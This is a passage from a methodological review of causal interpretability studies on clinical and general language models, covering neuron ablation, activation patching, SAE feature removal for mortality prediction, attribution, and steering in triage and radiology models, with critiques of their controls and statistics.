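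*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose model. The researchers gave the model ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect. Zeroing these neurons cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. By the usual standards, this would suggest that the selected neurons hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

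The researchers then replaced the 12 activations with values from questions about other capitals, and the preference didn't change. The neurons apparently supply a nearly constant signal required for answering any of these questions. Zeroing a set of "mortality neurons" could likewise change a model's mortality predictions only because the model uses those neurons to process any discharge note. Replacing their activations with values from patients who had a different outcome would be a better test.

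### Controls for an intervention

A random set of neurons is a fair comparison only if it has the same number of neurons from the same layer. Altering it should also change the activations by a similar amount, which researchers often overlook. If the chosen neuron usually has an activation of 4.0 and the random one 0.1, zeroing the first is a change 40 times as large, so a larger effect would not be surprising.

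Testing the altered model on an unrelated task helps to separate a specific effect from general damage. If zeroing a mortality neuron made the model equally worse at recognising fractures, the neuron would probably have a more general function. In the entity-cell experiments, suppressing the "Obama" neuron left the model's recall of facts about Trump almost intact, which is good evidence of a specific effect.

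The search for neurons or features can need its own control. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* shuffled the diagnosis labels between notes and repeated the whole search, to test whether it would find an effective steering direction even without a real link between notes and diagnoses. It also tried steering with the direction for the wrong group of diseases. A mortality study could shuffle the death labels in the same way.

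### When nothing changes

A model may use a neuron even if removing it doesn't change the prediction, because another neuron may have the same effect. Suppose one neuron tracks low blood pressure, another tracks norepinephrine, and the next layer uses whichever activation is higher. In a patient with both signs, removing either neuron leaves the predicted risk unchanged, and only removing both lowers it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such redundancy hides components from searches that disrupt them. Patching either activation into the model's run on a stable patient's note would reveal its effect. Researchers can also remove one set of neurons, then look for others whose removal now harms predictions more than it did before.

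Other parts of the network may also change their output in response to an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this when it removed layers from Chinchilla 7B, a language model, as it recalled facts. Self-repair happens partly because some late layers normally reduce the score of the leading answer. If a neuron adds 1.0 to the log-odds of death and a later layer usually cancels 0.6 of that, zeroing the neuron also ends the cancellation. The log-odds then fall by only 0.4, which understates the neuron's contribution.

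*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied individual attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) in several models, using a wide range of text. It found self-repair in many later layers, but the repair was incomplete and varied from case to case. Self-repair should therefore reduce an important neuron's effect more often than it eliminates it.

Redundancy may explain why Vankadaru and colleagues failed to steer hallucination, and why zeroing race-related features left racial bias unchanged in most of Ahsan and Wallace's tests on detailed notes. But the results would be the same if the model didn't use those units at all. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to remove larger sets of units or intervene in several layers at once.

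### Removing and patching whole layers

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, intervened on a much coarser scale. They tried to locate medical knowledge in five general and medical models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one experiment, they removed one layer at a time, asked the model questions, such as what side effects metformin has, and had GPT-4o score how much worse its answers were.

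Llama3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B usually still performed well with a layer removed, whereas the answers of Gemma3-27B and its medical version got much worse. If some models can lose an entire layer without much harm, removing one neuron may well have no noticeable effect on them. The experiment doesn't show that the important layers hold medical knowledge, because a model that produces gibberish without layer 10 will also fail non-medical questions, and the researchers didn't ask any for comparison.

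For activation patching, Marinescu and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. After "chest pain and shortness of breath" the expected diagnosis is angina, and after "chest pain and coughing" it is pneumonia. If D is the model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second, the effect of patching a layer is

P = [D(patched) − D(second prompt)] / [D(first prompt) − D(second prompt)]

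A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the first answer.

One pair of prompts comes close to testing outcome prediction. The model has to output "stable" or "dead" for a patient who took either 5 mg or 100 mg of amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure. The average effect at the best layer was 2.64 in Llama and 7.33 in Qwen-32B, but these results are hard to trust. In Qwen-32B, the standard deviation was 12.29, larger than the average.

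Values like these can arise when the model barely distinguishes between the doses. If D is 1.0 for the low dose, 0.9 for the high dose and 1.6 after patching, P is 7, even though the patch moved the score by only 0.7. The formula works only with pairs of prompts that the model clearly answers differently.

Most medical knowledge appeared to be in the first half of Llama's layers, but most analyses of Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B suggested it was in the second half. Researchers looking for mortality neurons therefore can't assume that the layer to search in one model will be the same in another.

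### Removing artifacts from a model of discharge notes

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, by Mu and Chen, provides the closest causal evidence on a patient outcome. They altered SAE features in models that use discharge notes to predict death within 30 days. Their main model was ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on MIMIC notes. They also used Clinical-Longformer, which can process 4,096 tokens at once, compared with 512 for ClinicalBERT.

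Their concern was that such models learn from artifacts, such as section templates and separators, that happen to go with the outcome at one hospital. Their method, CAST, tries to prevent this in four steps:

1. Train an SAE on one layer's activations from 200,000 MIMIC notes. The main version has 8,192 features, of which 64 can be active at each token.
2. Have a language model describe each feature and decide whether it is an artifact and whether it is related to mortality.
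3. Freeze the network up to that layer and subtract the artifact features from its output.
4. Train the remaining layers to predict death from what is left.

If h_t is the activation vector at token t, z_tj the activation of feature j, and d_j that feature's direction, the subtraction is

h̃_t = h_t − Σ_j z_tj d_j

where the sum covers only the artifact features. Everything else stays in place, including the part of h_t that the SAE can't reconstruct.

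Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled each feature based on the ten passages that activated it most. Mu and Chen ran the model three times and removed a feature only if all three runs labeled it a formatting or de-identification artifact unrelated to mortality. About half of the features labeled as artifacts in at least one run met this standard. But three runs of one model on the same passages can repeat the same mistake, and no clinician checked the labels.

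Some of the removed features may contain clinical information. One responds to ticked boxes such as "(x) yes", whose importance depends on the question beside the box. Another responds to phrases like "unchanged from admission except as noted". Mu and Chen acknowledge this risk and recommend expert review before clinical use.

The mortality label is even looser. Gemini judged 77% to 80% of ClinicalBERT's features to be related to mortality. This may be reasonable for discharge notes, since almost any illness has some bearing on survival, but such a broad label is little help in identifying the features that matter for risk.

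### Whether the removal helped

Mu and Chen tested whether the choice of blocked features mattered in ClinicalBERT. Blocking artifact features improved predictions relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. This is good evidence that CAST does more than disturb the network at random.

The comparison lacks two controls. The researchers matched the number of features removed but not how often those features were active. Removing 300 features that are each active on 1% of tokens takes away an average of three contributions per token, compared with 0.3 if each is active on 0.1% of tokens. The researchers also didn't test the removal of a random set of features. About four fifths of the features were labelled as mortality-related, so removing a random set might have done nearly as much harm.

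The later layers also trained with the features already missing, so they could learn to use what remained. The harm from blocking mortality-related features therefore suggests that the remaining activations couldn't fully replace them. Measuring how much an ordinary fine-tuned model uses these features would instead require removing them after training.

CAST's overall gains were modest. These results are for TopK features in layer 11:

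| Model | Test notes | AUROC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUROC, CAST | Precision-recall area, ordinary fine-tuning | Precision-recall area, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | MIMIC-IV | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.231 | 0.246 |
| Clinical-Longformer | MIMIC-IV | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| ClinicalBERT | MIMIC-III | 0.826 | 0.842 | 0.263 | 0.274 |
| Clinical-Longformer | MIMIC-III | 0.848 | 0.853 | 0.279 | 0.281 |

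Four of the eight versions of CAST tested on MIMIC-IV significantly improved AUROC, but none significantly improved the area under the precision-recall curve. The significance tests account for random variation in the selection of test patients but not in training, and each model was trained only once. Freezing ClinicalBERT up to layer 4 instead of layer 8 raised the AUROC of ordinary fine-tuning from 0.825 to 0.842, so changes in training alone can have effects nearly as large as CAST's.

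Deleting the visible artifacts from the text before training gave an AUROC of 0.855 for ClinicalBERT at layer 11, almost as good as CAST, but it didn't help at layer 8. Where simple deletion works, there is less reason to think the benefit depends on finding the right features inside the network.

Mu and Chen also emphasise better calibration. In the best case, which used ClinicalBERT with features from layer 8, CAST reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 21 to 13 percentage points. That is still very large when only 3.6% of the patients died. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), fell from 0.082 to 0.051, but predicting 3.6% for every patient would score better, at 0.035. Training weighted deaths about 26 times as heavily as survivals, which probably pushed the predicted risks far too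 high.

The results also don't show how CAST performs under a real shift to new conditions. MIMIC-III is older than MIMIC-IV and uses different templates, but it comes from the same hospital, and Mu and Chen say they don't regard it as a test of shift. MIMIC-III also supplied 120,000 of the notes used to train the SAEs. Notes from another hospital with its own templates would be a much harder test, and a more relevant one, because CAST is meant to remove local habits.

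### Features that raise or lower the predicted risk

After training, Mu and Chen estimated how much each remaining feature affects each prediction. If s is the model's score for death and ∇_t s is the gradient of that score at token t, feature j's attribution for a note is

A_j = Σ_t z_tj (∇_t s · d_j)

This formula estimates how much the score would fall if the feature were absent. It multiplies how active the feature is by how sensitive the score is to the feature's direction, then adds up the results over the note. For 30 notes, the researchers also removed features one at a time and measured the actual change. The estimated and measured rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.976, but the estimated sizes were off by 38% on average. The same formula would work for a neuron, with its activation in place of z_tj and the gradient with respect to that activation in place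 of the bracket.

These are some of the features with the largest average attributions in ClinicalBERT, taken from two kinds of SAE:

| Feature, as the language model described it | Average attribution | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft abdomen | +0.21 | "abd: soft, nt, nd, normal" |
| Palliative care | +0.18 | "round of palliative chemo" |
| Worsening or new symptoms | +0.15 | "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, drainage" |
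| Anxiety | +0.13 | "20mg daily for depression / anxiety" |
| Improvement of a condition | +0.09 | "area on buttocks has improved since admission" |
| Independent walking | −0.29 | "activity status: ambulatory - independent" |

If the score is the log-odds of death, the palliative-care feature raises the odds by about 20% and the walking feature lowers them by about 25%. Both effects make clinical sense, since clinicians offer palliative treatment to people with serious illness and patients who walk unaided tend to be less frail. Mobility features were among the strongest risk-lowering ones in all three kinds of SAE, so the mobility result doesn't depend on one kind.

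Both features may still reflect what clinicians wrote more than the patient's physiology. "Palliative" often records a clinician's view of the prognosis, and the activity line looks like a standard field in the discharge form. The walking feature's attribution shows only that the model predicts a lower risk when the feature is active, not that helping patients walk would prevent deaths.

The soft-abdomen feature is the odd one, because it raises the score more than the palliative care feature does even though "soft, nt, nd" (soft, not tender, not distended) is a reassuring finding. The automatic labelling also gave the feature the diagnosis code for abnormal bowel sounds.

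One explanation is that the attribution compares the feature with zero, as in the experiment on capital cities. Most discharge notes probably describe the abdomen. If the feature is active in nearly all of them, it may add about 0.21 to almost every patient's score and do little to distinguish those who die from those who survive. Alternatively, the phrase may appear alongside something else relevant to the outcome, such as a long admission examination copied into the discharge note.

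Researchers could test the first explanation by replacing the feature's activation with its average and checking whether the AUROC changes. They could test the second by rewording the phrase as "abdominal exam normal" and checking whether the predicted risk falls. Until someone runs these tests, the feature is a reason not to treat a large attribution as evidence that the model represents the patient's condition.

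Other feature names need the same caution. The main text calls the feature for worsening symptoms "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but the feature's sample passage reads like a list of reasons to call the doctor after going home. The "improvement" feature raises predicted risk, which makes more sense given its sample passage. The passage describes a sore area on the buttocks, which suggests a pressure injury, common in patients who can't move much.

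The features also look more sensible in the main text than in the full list. The main text includes metastatic disease (+0.04) and acute kidney failure (+0.02) among the top risk-raising features, but soft abdomen, anxiety and improvement, which all have larger attributions, appear only in the appendix.

### Attempts to correct missed hazards in triage

If a model's activations contain information about danger that its answers don't reflect, changing those activations might correct its mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), using 400 short cases. Physicians wrote half, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard.

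Basu and colleagues used two models. Steerling-8B, which passes information through 33,732 named medical concepts that users can adjust, detected 51 of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65. A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's activations contain far more information than its answers show.

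They tried to close this gap in four ways. In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard. They ran this on all 400 cases but reported corrections and losses only for the physician-written ones. In Qwen, they set 20 SAE features to their average level in correctly detected hazards. They also added a direction to Qwen's activations, equal to the average for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. They called this activation patching at layer 22 and a truthfulness vector at layer 23. The two methods are nearly identical, and both are steering by the definitions above.

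| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None reported |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
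| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

Changing the concepts in Steerling introduced more errors than it corrected and did no better than changing random concepts. Unexpectedly, switching off the hazard concepts gave the best result. Nearly all of the concepts had activations close to zero, so they probably contribute little to the model's answers. Steerling also generated text with some randomness, so rerunning it without changing any concepts might have changed some answers.

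Basu and colleagues suggest that the SAE intervention had no effect because later layers compensated for it. That is possible, but the SAE was also poorly suited to this test. It was trained on only 62,662 tokens and had 1,455 active features per token, so changing 20 of them may have been too little to matter. No answers changed in any condition, including the random one, so the intervention may also not have worked as intended. Making it much stronger until some answers changed would have ruled this out.

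Strong steering of Qwen worked best, with a net gain of 15 cases. At half that strength, the net gain was 10, while a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the direction probably carries relevant information. But the direction was calculated from the same cases it was tested on, and the study doesn't report how many of the 256 harmless cases became false alarms. A direction that simply made Qwen recommend urgent care more often would also correct many misses and lose few detections, without improving its judgement.

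The gap between knowledge and action is also smaller than it first appears. The study detected hazards by searching the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, Qwen's measured sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%. Some of the "corrected" answers may therefore have changed only in wording. The hazards also included 21 cases about privacy, where a good answer might not mention urgent care.

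The probe's task was easier than its AUROC suggests. Physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest were real messages. A probe that could only tell invented cases from real messages would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already reached 0.964 at the first layer tested, so differences in vocabulary may explain much of its success. Basu and colleagues show convincingly that these interventions were unreliable, but not that Qwen represented the hazards almost perfectly.

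### Steering findings in a radiology model

Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, tested whether a model that writes reports from X-rays uses its internal representations of findings. The company Harrison.ai developed both the model and the test. For each of 41 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, the researchers took the difference between the model's average activations for cases with and without the finding. Each difference gave a direction in the model's activations. These directions separated new cases with the finding from those without it well, with an average AUROC of 0.873 for 17 chest findings and 0.895 for 24 bone and joint findings.

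They then steered the model on images without the finding. At every token they added

Δ = strength × s × d

where d is the finding's direction, with length 1, and s is the average length of the activation vector. They measured how the score changed for the first token of the finding's name. Subtracting the direction (strength −1) lowered the score for all 41 findings. Adding it raised the score at both strengths tested (1 and 2) for 19.

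For 21 findings, the score fell whether Mall and colleagues added or subtracted the finding's direction. For atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), it fell by 4.44 after subtraction and by 7.44 after addition. They conclude that every direction is reliable at least for suppressing its finding, but a simpler explanation is that the intervention disrupted the model. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation vector, and they report no comparison with a random direction of the same size.

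The 19 findings that responded in both directions are better evidence, since general damage wouldn't explain why the score rose in one direction and fell in the other. For pacemakers, it fell by 2.18 and rose by 5.86. But the researchers measured only the score for each finding's first token. Several findings begin with the same word ("joint effusion", "joint replacement"), and some of the steering directions are very similar, so the steering may not have been specific to one finding. The change in a single score also doesn't show whether the model would report the finding, which depends on the other tokens' scores too.

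*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) uses a more direct measure for this kind of model. It alters one SAE feature at a time and selects features by how the change affects different types of clinical error in the written report. The equivalent for a mortality model would be to alter a feature and measure the change in the predicted probability of death. Measuring the changes in predicted readmission and length of stay as well would show whether the feature affects the predicted risk of death in particular.
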